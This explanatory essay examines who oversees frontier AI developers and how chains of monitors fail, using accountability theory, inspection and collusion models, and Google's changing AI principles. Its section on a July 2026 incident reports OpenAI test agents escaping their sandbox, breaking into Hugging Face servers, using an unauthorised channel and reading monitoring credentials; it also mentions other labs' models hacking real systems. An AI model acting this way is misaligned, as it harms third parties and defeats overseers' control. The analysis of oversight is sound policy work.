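# Who oversees AI development, and who oversees the overseers

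## What oversight of AI development is, and why overseers need overseeing

Oversight of AI development means watching how companies build, test and release AI models, with some power to question, correct or stop what they do. It mainly concerns the frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their own boards and staff oversee them, as do outside testing organisations, government agencies, courts and legislatures. Each of these overseers has its own limits and interests. A board may want the product released, a testing firm may want the next contract, and a government may want the technology for its army. The overseers therefore need oversight too, a problem much older than AI.

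### Oversight and accountability

Oversight differs from accountability, though people often use the words interchangeably. Oversight is watching with some power to intervene, and it can happen while the work is still going on. Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens described it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is the person or organisation that has to answer to the forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a superior.

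Bovens listed seven conditions for accountability: (1) an actor has a relationship with a forum, (2) the actor is obliged to come forward, (3) it must explain and justify, (4) the conduct it explains is its own, (5) the forum can ask questions, (6) the forum can pass judgement, and (7) the actor may face consequences. Some scholars would drop the last condition and count reporting and debate as enough. Bovens kept it because an actor who cannot be penalised is only handing over information. The forum need not punish anyone, and the penalty may be a fine, a lost post or bad publicity.

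Under this definition, transparency alone is not accountability, because publishing a safety report does not make a company answer to anyone in particular who can question it. However, the forum need not impose the consequences itself. Bovens pointed to ombudsmen and audit offices, which expose mismanagement but usually have to rely on a parliament to correct it. An outside assessor, an organisation separate from the developer that tests its models or audits its practices, is often in the same position, and its findings change little unless someone with power acts on them.

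Dubnick and O'Kelly (2019), in *Dissecting the Semantics of Accountability and Its Misuse*, objected that the image of a forum is too narrow. They added two other settings, the "agora" and the "bazaar", which is a space of ground-level exchange between different actors. The objection has some merit for AI companies, since competitors, customers and staff who might resign all put pressure on them without formally judging them. But the narrow definition is more practical in one way, because anyone can check which of its conditions an arrangement meets.

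Accountability in Bovens's sense comes after the fact, though he noted that expecting to be held to account also shapes conduct beforehand. Oversight includes acting earlier, for example by halting a dangerous test instead of asking months later, as a forum must, why nobody halted it.

### Development and use

Oversight of AI development covers four stages of a model's life. In training, the developer runs the computation that gives the model its abilities. In testing, staff or outsiders measure what the model can do and how it behaves. In internal use, the developer uses the model for its own work, such as writing code or helping to build the next model. At release, customers get access to the model.

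Oversight of use deals with the hospital, bank or school that applies a finished model, and with the people affected. It needs different overseers from oversight of development. A medical regulator can judge a diagnostic tool without knowing much about how the developer trained the model. But an overseer who watches only the customers will not hear about an accident that happens in a laboratory before a model's release, and that gap mattered a good deal in 2026.

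### How overseers go wrong

The simplest way for oversight to fail is through error. *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?* (Howell, 2024) started from what economists call the agency problem, in which companies know far more about their own activities than their regulators do. With AI, Howell added, the companies themselves are still learning what their systems can do, so even a candid company may give regulators inaccurate information. Nat Purser, whose research institute wants compulsory audits for frontier developers, said in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful because it is harder to understand why they do what they do.

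Overseers can also fail because of their motives. Payments or the hope of future work can corrupt them. Under an industry's influence, a regulator can come to serve the companies rather than the public, which is called regulatory capture. An overseer can also abuse its power to punish critics or favour friends.

People usually sum up this problem with the phrase *quis custodiet ipsos custodes?*, "who will guard the guards themselves?", from the sixth Satire of the Roman poet Juvenal, who wrote in the first and second centuries. The original passage is about marriage and is unkind to women. Friends advise a husband to lock up his wife and set guards over her, and the speaker replies that she will plan ahead and begin with the guards. In a longer version, which an Oxford student found in a manuscript in 1899, the guards keep her secrets and take her favours as payment, though modern editors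 doubt that these lines belong in the poem. The husband's plan fails because of collusion, an agreement in which a monitor hides what it found in return for some benefit. If he set a second guard over the first, his wife would have to win over that guard too.

In *The Federalist 51* (1788), a newspaper essay defending the proposed American constitution, James Madison wrote that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary". Since they are not, he argued, a constitution must let the government control the governed and then "oblige it to controul itself". Madison considered elections the main control on government, but thought them insufficient without rivalry between offices, each with the means and the motive to resist the others. This required the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others, and to depend on the others as little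 as possible for their pay.

He made an exception for judges. Their work requires rare qualifications, so it might be better to appoint them by whatever method finds qualified people, and permanent tenure soon frees them from any sense of debt to whoever appointed them. Qualified people are also scarce in AI, since, as Howell noted, developers and regulators compete to hire them. But an assessor who hopes to work for a developer next year lacks the independence that tenure gives judges.

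### Who watches the developers at the end of 2026

Inside each company, the board and the staff are the first overseers. OpenAI, for example, has a Safety and Security Committee, but a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board observed in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026) that its decisions are not public. Outside assessors mostly work at a developer's invitation, although six companies have now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Among regulators, the United States has a small testing centre in the Commerce Department and, since October, a White House "Super Intelligence Force" led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. The vice president and the treasury secretary also sit on it, according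 to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Courts and legislatures oversee developers less directly, through lawsuits, hearings and the laws that several states have passed.

Much of this rests on voluntary commitments, public promises that no law obliges a company to make or keep. The plan for external auditors comes from an accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed with President Trump in September. AP described it as voluntary and reported that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". The deadline for hiring the auditors came later, from a 3 December meeting where administration officials and the companies discussed how to carry out the accord. CNA reported that the companies also agreed there to "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, so at that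 step, at least, the companies' own directors would judge compliance.

The government's testing centre is poorly placed to make up for it. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the centre has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told AP that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the industry. Others think that closeness to the president might bring the centre money and standing. Either way, people who rely on the centre to check the companies now also need to know who oversees it.

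### The July incident and what followed

In July 2026 OpenAI was internally testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in computer security. The models worked as agents, carrying out long series of steps on their own. They escaped the isolated environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no person had directed them to. OpenAI (2026) said that all the evidence indicated the agents were narrowly focused on getting the solutions to the test. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

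In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents communicating through an unauthorised channel and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know what the team had seen in May, or did not grasp what it meant, and the tests resumed. The public learned of the break-in from the victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, its investigators made the connection the next day, and the company announced its part on 21 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

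The staff on call in June had the alert but misjudged it, and the leaders who could have acted in July lacked the information. More monitoring alone would not have fixed either failure. The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems, where, Axios reported, they could read credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool.

The incident also shows why development and use need separate oversight. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the company had left its deployment safeguards off to measure the models' full capabilities. Rules that apply only when a product reaches customers would not have covered the prototype.

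In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios. OpenAI called its own case a "warning shot" and voluntarily delayed both training runs for its most advanced models and the release of its next model, Astra.

Most of the explanation was also voluntary. OpenAI published a technical report and asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an outside analysis, but limited that analysis to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings of May and June, which bear most on how well the company monitored itself. The Alabama attorney general's subpoena to OpenAI in August comes closer to accountability as Bovens defined it, because it legally requires the company to answer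 to a particular official, with penalties for refusing.

Calls for outside checks multiplied in the autumn, some of them from the industry. In September OpenAI endorsed a bill to make companies submit their models to third-party review, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reported. An AP-NORC poll that month found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and promised to investigate AI companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). By early December members of Congress had put forward three substantial proposals, none of which has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found the same basic design in all three: a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations,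 and a government power to block dangerous models.

Outside testers may find a problem without being able to make the company fix it. Miranda Bogen, who once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta and now works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, has said that testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) also mentions a paper she co-wrote, which warns of capture and of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from newcomers. A developer's support for audits is welcome evidence that it would accept them, but also a reason to look closely at who would do the auditing.

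### Five questions for every overseer

The same five questions can be put to a company board, an outside assessor, a regulator or a legislature:

1. Who appoints it?
2. Who pays it?
3. What may it see?
4. What may it order?
5. Who can punish or remove it?

Madison's two tests of independence are who appoints an overseer and who pays it. What the overseer can see and what it can order come from Bovens's conditions for accountability. A forum, the body an actor answers to, has little to ask about without information, and it can't hold the actor to account if its judgements have no consequences. When we ask who can punish or remove the overseer, the overseer becomes the actor who has to answer.

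An overseer can do well on one question and badly on another. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, is an example from outside AI development. According to a founding member's essay in Just Security, Meta chose many of the first members, but the board now does its own recruiting. Meta is still the only contributor to the trust that funds the board. The board's rulings on individual cases bind the company, but its wider recommendations do not. The founding member says the funding has not compromised the board's independence, which may be true, but the member sits on the board.

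How much an overseer can see depends largely on where it works. Of the three bills before Congress, the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they are used, even internally. The other two would leave the testing to independent verification organisations, as Hashim and colleagues explained. Government evaluators would probably see more, but they would also give the state access to the most powerful technology that private companies own, and citizens may reasonably want to know what else the state would do with that access.

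A government can give AI developers orders before it publishes any rules. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that in June 2026 Anthropic took two new models offline to comply with a Trump administration directive barring foreign nationals from using them, and OpenAI limited a new model to customers the administration approved. An executive order that month set up a voluntary system for the government to examine models for up to 30 days before release. The White House completed the testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without the text, outsiders had no agreed standard for judging whether the government was vetting models fairly.

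Removal is the hardest of the five to assess, because the power to remove a bad overseer can also be used to silence a good one. AP reported that the Commerce Department's testing centre got a new director in April 2026 who lost the post within days, and that the next director resigned after a few months. A dismissal can be a check on the overseer or interference with it, depending on who ordered it, why, and whether that person has to explain it to anyone.

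## How chains of monitors work and fail

Anyone who can dismiss an overseer may misuse that power, so they need an overseer too. If every monitor needs a monitor, the chain never ends. Economists study such chains with simple games in which each party does whatever benefits it most. The games leave out much about real inspectors and companies, but they give exact conditions under which a monitor will do its job.

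### Where the chain can stop

In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), the economist Leonid Hurwicz contrasted Juvenal's question with an older, more hopeful view. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that a guardian of the city must not get drunk, and Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. If Juvenal was right to trust no guard, enforcement looks impossible, because every guard would need another and the supply is finite. Having each guardian watch several others only delays the problem, because guardians have limited time.

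Lawmakers write rules for a game of legal moves, but people play what Hurwicz called the "true game", which also includes illegal moves such as taking a bribe. Enforcement succeeds when the illegal moves are less attractive than the legal ones. A chain of guardians can therefore end with anyone who prefers to keep the rules, whether out of conscience or self-interest.

Hurwicz coined the word "intervenors" for people who act from conscience. Their ethical standards rule out corruption, and they have enough power, money or standing to discourage misconduct among the guardians below them. He thought they might be rare but had no doubt that they exist. His example was judges who honestly try to apply the constitution as they understand it. He thought Glaucon had assumed that all guardians are like this.

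Self-interest can also lead monitors to enforce the rules. Suppose inspectors and their supervisors are both corrupt, but the supervisors hold elected office. Voters can remove the supervisors, which gives them a reason to keep the inspectors honest. Hurwicz also described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share up to theirs. Unelected higher judicial officials set up a sting and had the corrupt members arrested. The officials did not need to be unusually virtuous to do this, because the arrests helped their careers and protected them from blame.

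His last arrangement is a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. Every guard is watched, and three guards are enough.

Each of these answers rests on assumptions. Hurwicz stated that the voters need free elections, but they also need to find out about the corruption and care enough to vote on it. Finding out would be hard with AI development, where even OpenAI did not know for several days in July that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. The sting needed senior officials who stood to gain from exposing the bribes. In the circle, Hurwicz assumed that watching a guard makes him truthful, which is the point in doubt. The economist Bruno Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objected that the circle invites collusion, because each guard has some indirect power over the guard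 who watches him. He added that real monitors seldom answer to the people they monitor, even indirectly.

Hurwicz claimed only that the regress is avoidable. He accepted that some rules cannot be enforced in some societies, and gave Prohibition in the United States as a likely example. Whether a particular inspector will do the job depends on what the inspector and the inspected firm each stand to gain or lose.

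### The inspection game

Models of inspection go back to work on arms control in the 1960s. In the simplest version, a firm decides whether to cut a corner, for instance by skipping a safety test, and an inspector decides whether to inspect. Neither knows what the other has chosen. The firm gains *g* by cutting the corner and loses *F* if the inspector catches it. The inspector loses *c* by inspecting and gains *r* (a bonus, a promotion or professional pride) by catching the firm.

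Suppose *g* = 10, *F* = 50, *c* = 1 and *r* = 5. If the inspector always looked, the firm would always comply, since cutting the corner would leave it 40 worse off. But inspecting a firm that always complies wastes money, so the inspector would stop. The firm would then start cheating, the inspector would resume inspections, and the cycle would repeat.

The only stable outcome, or equilibrium, is one in which both sides act unpredictably, each at the rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing course:

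- The firm is indifferent between cheating and complying when the expected fine equals the gain. If the inspector looks with probability *q*, this means *qF* = *g*, so *q* = *g*/*F* = 10/50, or 20%.
- The inspector is indifferent between looking and staying at home when the expected reward equals the cost. If the firm cheats with probability *p*, this means *pr* = *c*, so *p* = *c*/*r* = 1/5, also 20%.

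In the formulas, how often the firm cheats depends only on the inspector's cost and reward, and how often the inspector inspects depends only on the firm's gain and fine. Doubling the fine therefore halves the number of inspections but does not change how often the firm cheats, while doubling the inspector's reward halves cheating.

| Case | Firm cheats | Inspector inspects |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 20% | 20% |
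| Fine doubled to 100 | 20% | 10% |
| Inspector's reward doubled to 10 | 10% | 20% |
| Inspector bound in advance to a rate of 21% | 0% | 21% |

The political scientist George Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, proved the result about fines for a game between drivers who may speed and police who may patrol. He called the mistake of treating a responsive opponent as a fixed probability the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can treat rain as a fixed probability because it doesn't respond to umbrellas, but police respond to drivers. A higher fine may reduce speeding for a while, but once the police notice, they patrol less and speeding returns to its old level. Rewards for good behaviour have the same effect.

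Tsebelis applied the argument to regulated industries, where agencies also prefer to enforce the law when firms break it and to relax when firms comply. He concluded that anyone who wants fewer violations should change the monitoring agency's payoffs. This advice is unusual, since political debate about regulation tends to focus on the size of the fines.

The result holds only when the fine exceeds the gain from cheating. If the fine is smaller, the firm would cheat even if the inspector came every time. With a gain of 10, raising the fine from 5 to 50 therefore reduces cheating, but raising it further does not. Similarly, an inspector whose reward is smaller than the cost of looking will never look. That could happen in an agency where a serious finding annoys superiors and brings the staff nothing. Critics' fear that the White House could mute the findings of the Commerce Department's testing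 centre is partly a fear about this reward, *r*.

The evidence from actual crime is thin. Tsebelis found indirect support in a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found no rigorous confirmation that penalties deter crime. But the review also called the evidence "woefully inadequate" for estimating the size of any effect, so it cannot establish that the effect is zero. Tsebelis noted that legal systems tend to become stricter when crime rises, which would make a real deterrent effect harder to see. His formal argument is more robust, since he showed that the same rates emerge when players do not know each other's payoffs exactly, or merely switch to whatever worked better last time.

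The outcome changes if the inspector can publicly commit to an inspection rate. At 21%, the firm's expected fine is 10.5, slightly more than its gain of 10, so it stops cheating. Tsebelis noted that any rate above the equilibrium has this effect, but that the police would then want to relax. An inspector who stays at 21% keeps paying for inspections that never catch anyone. Economists call this time inconsistency, when a plan that was worth announcing is no longer worth carrying out, and it also affects companies' promises. A law that fixes a minimum number of inspections, with dates drawn by lot, removes the inspector's choice.

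Raising the fine also becomes useful again when inspectors commit to an inspection rate. If the fine doubles to 100, a rate just over 10% is enough to prevent all cheating, at half the cost. Without that commitment, a legislature that raises penalties may only be saving the inspectors some work.

A published schedule makes it easy to count inspections, but the count shows little about how thorough they were. An inspector can arrive on the right day and still overlook problems, either through carelessness or because the firm has rewarded the inspector for doing so.

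### The price of silence

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) models an organisation with three levels. A principal, such as an owner or a government, hires a supervisor to watch an agent who does the work. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that the agent would prefer to keep from the principal. The supervisor can't forge evidence but can hide it, and the agent can pay the supervisor to do so. Tirole argued that such collusion may greatly reduce both supervisors' effort and the information that reaches the principal.

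The principal can prevent such a deal by making honesty worth more to the supervisor than the agent would pay for silence. With a term added for the risk of exposure, the condition is:

*R* + *pL* ≥ *S*

Here *R* is what the monitor gains by reporting a fault instead of hiding it, *p* is the chance that a cover-up is discovered, *L* is what the monitor would then lose, and *S* is the most the firm would pay for silence.

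In an example with invented figures, an assessor finds a fault that would delay an AI model's launch by three months, costing the developer $200 million. The audit fee is $2 million whatever the assessor reports, so *R* is zero. If the assessor hides the fault, it has a 10% chance of being found out and losing $30 million in business and damages, so its expected loss is $3 million. Any payment from the developer between $3 million and $200 million would leave both better off, ignoring the harm to the public.

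Instead of cash, the developer could buy an assessor's leniency with a consulting contract that carries $4 million of profit, which would look like ordinary business. The two sides might not even discuss it if assessors have noticed that developers rehire the ones who cause no trouble. If someone other than the developer chose and paid the assessor, the developer could no longer offer rehiring as a reward. Researchers have tested this remedy in a field experiment on auditors' pay.

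Heavier penalties alone would not close such a gap. With a 10% chance of exposure, the assessor would have to face a loss of $2 billion, which a firm earning $2 million fees could not pay. Changing several terms at once works better. If a quicker repair cut the cost of the delay to $12 million, and checks on the assessor raised the chance of exposure to 50%, the assessor's expected loss of $15 million would exceed anything the developer would offer. A rule that lets a developer release a model in stages while it repairs a fault might therefore encourage honest auditing more than a larger fine on auditors would, though it would also let some customers use a model with a known fault.

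A firm can also pay a monitor not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extended Tirole's model to deals made before any inspection, in which the supervisor stops monitoring. It found that the principal can disregard these deals when monitoring is cheap and likely to produce information. Testing a frontier model thoroughly is expensive, so this finding may not apply. Such a deal is also hard to prove, because no one has hidden a finding. A narrow scope can also leave things unexamined without any corruption, as when the outside analysis of the Hugging Face break-in left out the earlier warnings.

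An agent who cannot bribe a monitor may still be able to silence them with threats. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, studied a monitor whom the agent can punish for speaking up. If the principal intervenes whenever the monitor reports something and never otherwise, the agent can infer from an intervention that the monitor talked. Acting promptly on every report therefore makes the threat more effective. A regulator can give informants some cover by also investigating at random, so that an investigation does not prove that anyone spoke. This matters particularly in a small research team, where only a few people could have known about a fault.

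### When each monitor can buy off the next

Tirole's model has an honest principal at the top. Strulovici asked what happens when no such person exists and every monitor answers only to another monitor. In his model, the first monitor investigates a possible crime and may accuse the suspect. A second monitor checks whether that accusation rests on evidence and may accuse the first of making it up. A third checks the second, and so on. Monitors care only about money, and any monitor who uncovers wrongdoing by the person one step below can take a bribe from that person to keep quiet.

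To stop a monitor from selling silence, the reward for exposing someone must be at least as large as the penalty that person would escape. But a large reward tempts the monitor to accuse people without investigating. Only the risk of being exposed by the next monitor deters this, and because investigations sometimes fail, the penalty for lying must be larger than the reward. The next monitor then needs a reward at least as large as that penalty, and so is even more tempted to make false accusations. Rewards must therefore keep growing along the chain, and any real budget eventually runs out. The monitor at that point has no reason to be truthful, so the one below has no honest checker and no reason to be truthful either, and the same follows for each monitor down to the first. Under these assumptions, Strulovici's answer to Juvenal's question of who will guard the guards is that no one will.

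The theorem assumes that people have a lot of foresight. Suppose an investigation costs 1, succeeds half the time when there is something to find, and can never earn a reward above 10. By Strulovici's formula, rewards must then grow by at least 5.3% at each step, so they pass the limit within about 45 steps. The first monitor would be lying because of what somebody 45 levels up would do, and few people reason that far ahead.

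In practice, a chain of monitors usually ends after three or four levels with someone nobody watches. The honesty of everyone below may then depend on that person's conscience or independent motives, much as Hurwicz's answer depended on intervenors and voters. Strulovici also concluded that institutions need some people who behave ethically.

It also matters whether monitors can invent evidence. Tirole's supervisor can hide evidence but not invent it, so the principal can offer a large reward for bad news without attracting false accusations. Strulovici's monitors can invent accusations, which causes much of the difficulty. Some findings about AI models are close to Tirole's case. If an assessor reports that a certain input makes a model give instructions for a cyberattack, someone else can try the input. A finding that a company has a poor safety culture is much harder to verify, so a bonus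 for such findings would risk encouraging false ones.

### Planted violations

A monitor who takes no bribes may still be lazy. David Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) proposes a contract for monitors whose work takes effort that no one else can observe. A 2010 working paper version begins with Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to check every night whether the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can report one without counting. A bonus for finding none has the same flaw. If she pays him a flat wage, he has no reason to lie, but he still has no incentive to count the money.

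In Rahman's solution, Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Ann already knows the right answer and Bob can find it only by counting, so she doesn't need to watch him or hire someone else to.

If Ann takes money on one night in ten, Bob can skip the count, always report that all is well, and still collect his wage nine times out of ten. Rahman therefore made the reward larger for the rarer answer. In his formal example, a monitor called Robinson watches a worker called Friday, and watching takes effort worth 1 to Robinson. The owner usually tells Friday to work but sometimes secretly tells him to shirk. If Friday has orders to shirk 10% of the time, Robinson gets 10 for correctly reporting shirking and about 1.11 for correctly reporting work. Watching earns him 2 on average,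 or 1 after subtracting his effort. Guessing also earns him 1 on average, whichever answer he gives, so slightly higher pay makes watching the better choice.

Rahman also used this approach against the infinite regress. If a monitor's neglect shows up in the test results, the owner can discourage it. Some kinds of neglect may never show up, because they produce statistically the same results as proper monitoring, whatever the workers do. But a monitor who neglects the job in this way still catches the workers' violations, so the owner can tolerate it.

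Many organisations already run tests like this. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of bombs onto the screens of airport baggage inspectors. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, have smuggled nuclear materials across the US border to test the patrols. Police departments in Oakland and New York left wallets containing marked money near patrol officers to see who would hand them in. A company could send false alerts to the staff who watch its AI agents, and might learn what OpenAI learned from a real alert in June without waiting for a real one.

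Several things limit the contract's use. Rare tests need very large rewards. If the owner plants a violation only 1% of the time, the reward for catching it rises to 100. Planting a violation can also mean losing work, as when Friday does not work in Rahman's example, although Rahman suggested that a harmless signal such as a change of socks could serve instead. The test must also stay secret. If Friday tells Robinson what his orders were, both can take the day off and Robinson still gets paid. Rahman pointed out that not sharing this information is also an equilibrium, but that offers little assurance where the monitor and the monitored can easily talk.

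The basic contract also handles real violations badly, because Bob loses his wage if he honestly reports a theft that Ann did not plant. This does no harm in Rahman's model, where the contract keeps everyone obedient and unplanned thefts do not happen. A restaurant with an actual thief would have to score Bob only on the nights with planted thefts and investigate his other reports separately.

For AI, a government could hide known flaws in a model and see whether an assessor reports them. If it asked the developer to plant the flaws, the developer would know which flaws its own assessor was being tested on. To plant them itself, the government would need skilled staff and deep access to the model. The planted flaws would also have to resemble real ones, and they could not include kinds of flaws that nobody has thought of yet. The scheme still depends on an honest person at the top because,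 as Strulovici noted, it fails if the principal and the monitored party collude.

### What several monitors add

An obvious remedy for an unreliable monitor is to add more monitors. Suppose three assessors test the same model, and each misses a serious fault 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

Now add a 20% chance that something compromises all three together, in which case none of them reports the fault. The other 80% of the time they work independently as before. The chance that nobody reports the fault becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.027, or about 22%, roughly eight times as high.

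| Number of assessors | No common failure | 10% chance of common failure | 20% chance of common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 37% | 44% |
| 2 | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 12% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 10% | 20% |

The percentages in the table are the chance that a fault goes unreported. A second assessor lowers that chance a good deal in every column. Beyond that, adding assessors can never bring it below the chance of common failure. When the chance of common failure is 20%, adding a fourth assessor helps only as much as keeping three and lowering that chance to 18.4%. Two assessors with a 10% chance of common failure do better than any number with a 20% chance. These rates are invented. The number of assessors would matter more if the chance of common failure were well under 1%, but a figure that low would be hard to justify where a single company or government has influence over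 all of them.

Even the 2.7% figure assumes that one report is enough to stop a release. If at least two of the three assessors had to agree, the chance of missing the fault would be about 22%, with no common failure. But acting on a single report also stops more sound models. If each assessor wrongly reports a fault in 5% of sound models, about 14% of sound models will receive at least one false report. Strulovici mentioned a related trade-off, in which several monitors at each level may make collusion harder but must then reach a collective decision about what they found.

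Adding assessors raises the price of buying their silence, but perhaps not by enough to prevent it. In the invented example of the delayed launch, if three assessors would each accept a $4 million contract, the developer could pay $12 million to avoid losing $200 million from the delay.

Assessors can fail together for ordinary reasons. If developers pay all the assessors, each has the same reason to avoid upsetting them. Shared staff can have a similar effect, and the shortage of experts that Howell described makes sharing more likely. Assessors who learned their trade at the same few companies may overlook the same faults, and may hope to work there again. Even honest assessors can all go wrong if they rely on one developer for information, because they will all miss a fault in a system that the developer shows to nobody.

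Governments can also be a common cause of failure. The Commerce Department's testing centre and the White House's Super Intelligence Force are both in the executive branch, under one president. If the same administration also licensed the private verification organisations that two of the bills before Congress would rely on, it could put pressure on all of them at once, and so could an industry that had captured it. A government that already has two or three competent assessors would usually gain more by giving one of them separate funding, a different political master and staff from outside the industry than by hiring another on the same terms.

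## How companies' published AI principles have changed

Overseers need a standard to judge a company by. Where the law doesn't set one, they usually rely on a document that the company wrote and can rewrite. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all changed theirs since 2018. Some changes removed limits the companies had set for themselves, and others added limits.

A statement of principles describes the work a company will and will not take on. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a product. A mission statement gives an organisation's purpose, and American charities must include one in their tax returns. A safety framework specifies which model capabilities require which safeguards. A company can loosen one of these documents while tightening another, and Google once did both on the same day.

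### Project Maven and Google's first principles

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP, says the project aimed to help weapons systems identify targets. Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) says that thousands of Google employees signed a petition in April asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership, and that dozens resigned in May.

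Google confirmed that it would not renew the contract. Days later, on 7 June, it published its first AI principles. In *AI at Google: our principles*, Google set out seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and then four kinds of "AI applications we will not pursue":

1. technologies that "cause or are likely to cause overall harm"
2. weapons and other technologies with the "principal purpose or implementation" of injuring people or directly helping others to injure them
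3. technologies that gather or use information for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms"
4. technologies "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights"

Google's list was narrower than some later accounts of it. For example, SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) described a ban on AI tools that could be used for weapons or surveillance, which would cover almost any capable AI tool. The list itself covered technologies whose main purpose or application was to injure people, and surveillance that broke international norms. The first item on the list also allowed Google to accept a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed it.

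Google said in the same post that it would continue to work with governments and the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

Google called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development", but also said it was willing to adapt its approach over time. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that Pichai did not say how anyone would hold Google to them. In Bovens's terms, Google had described its future conduct without naming a forum that could question it or impose consequences.

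In 2018, Google also removed an older promise, the motto "Don't be evil", from the opening of its code of conduct. It kept the phrase in the closing line, so the common claim that the motto was removed entirely is wrong.

### What Google removed in February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the seven objectives and four exclusions with three broad tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reports that the passage on applications Google would not pursue, which appeared in Bloomberg's screenshots of the old page, was missing from the new one.

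The change is easiest to see in the wording on international law. In 2018 Google ruled out technologies whose purpose violated it. The replacement text, Google's *AI Principles*, promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align the company's work with user goals, social responsibility, and accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". That is harsh, but the new wording is harder for outsiders to check. Critics could use the old wording to argue that Google had promised not to build a particular technology, whereas Google can now answer that it applied due diligence, whatever it built. Google also now lists user goals beside human rights without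 explaining which comes first when the user is a police force or an army.

Google kept some of the old text. Its 2018 principles already required it to weigh benefits against risks, and it still promises to build and deploy AI where the likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". But it removed the last three exclusions, which had applied regardless of the benefits.

Google gave its reasons in Google's *Responsible AI*, a post published the same day by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president. They made three arguments:

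- AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use.
- The G7, the International Organization for Standardization and several democratic governments had published common frameworks for AI.
- Countries were competing for leadership in AI, and "democracies should lead in AI development", with companies and governments that share democratic values working together to support national security.

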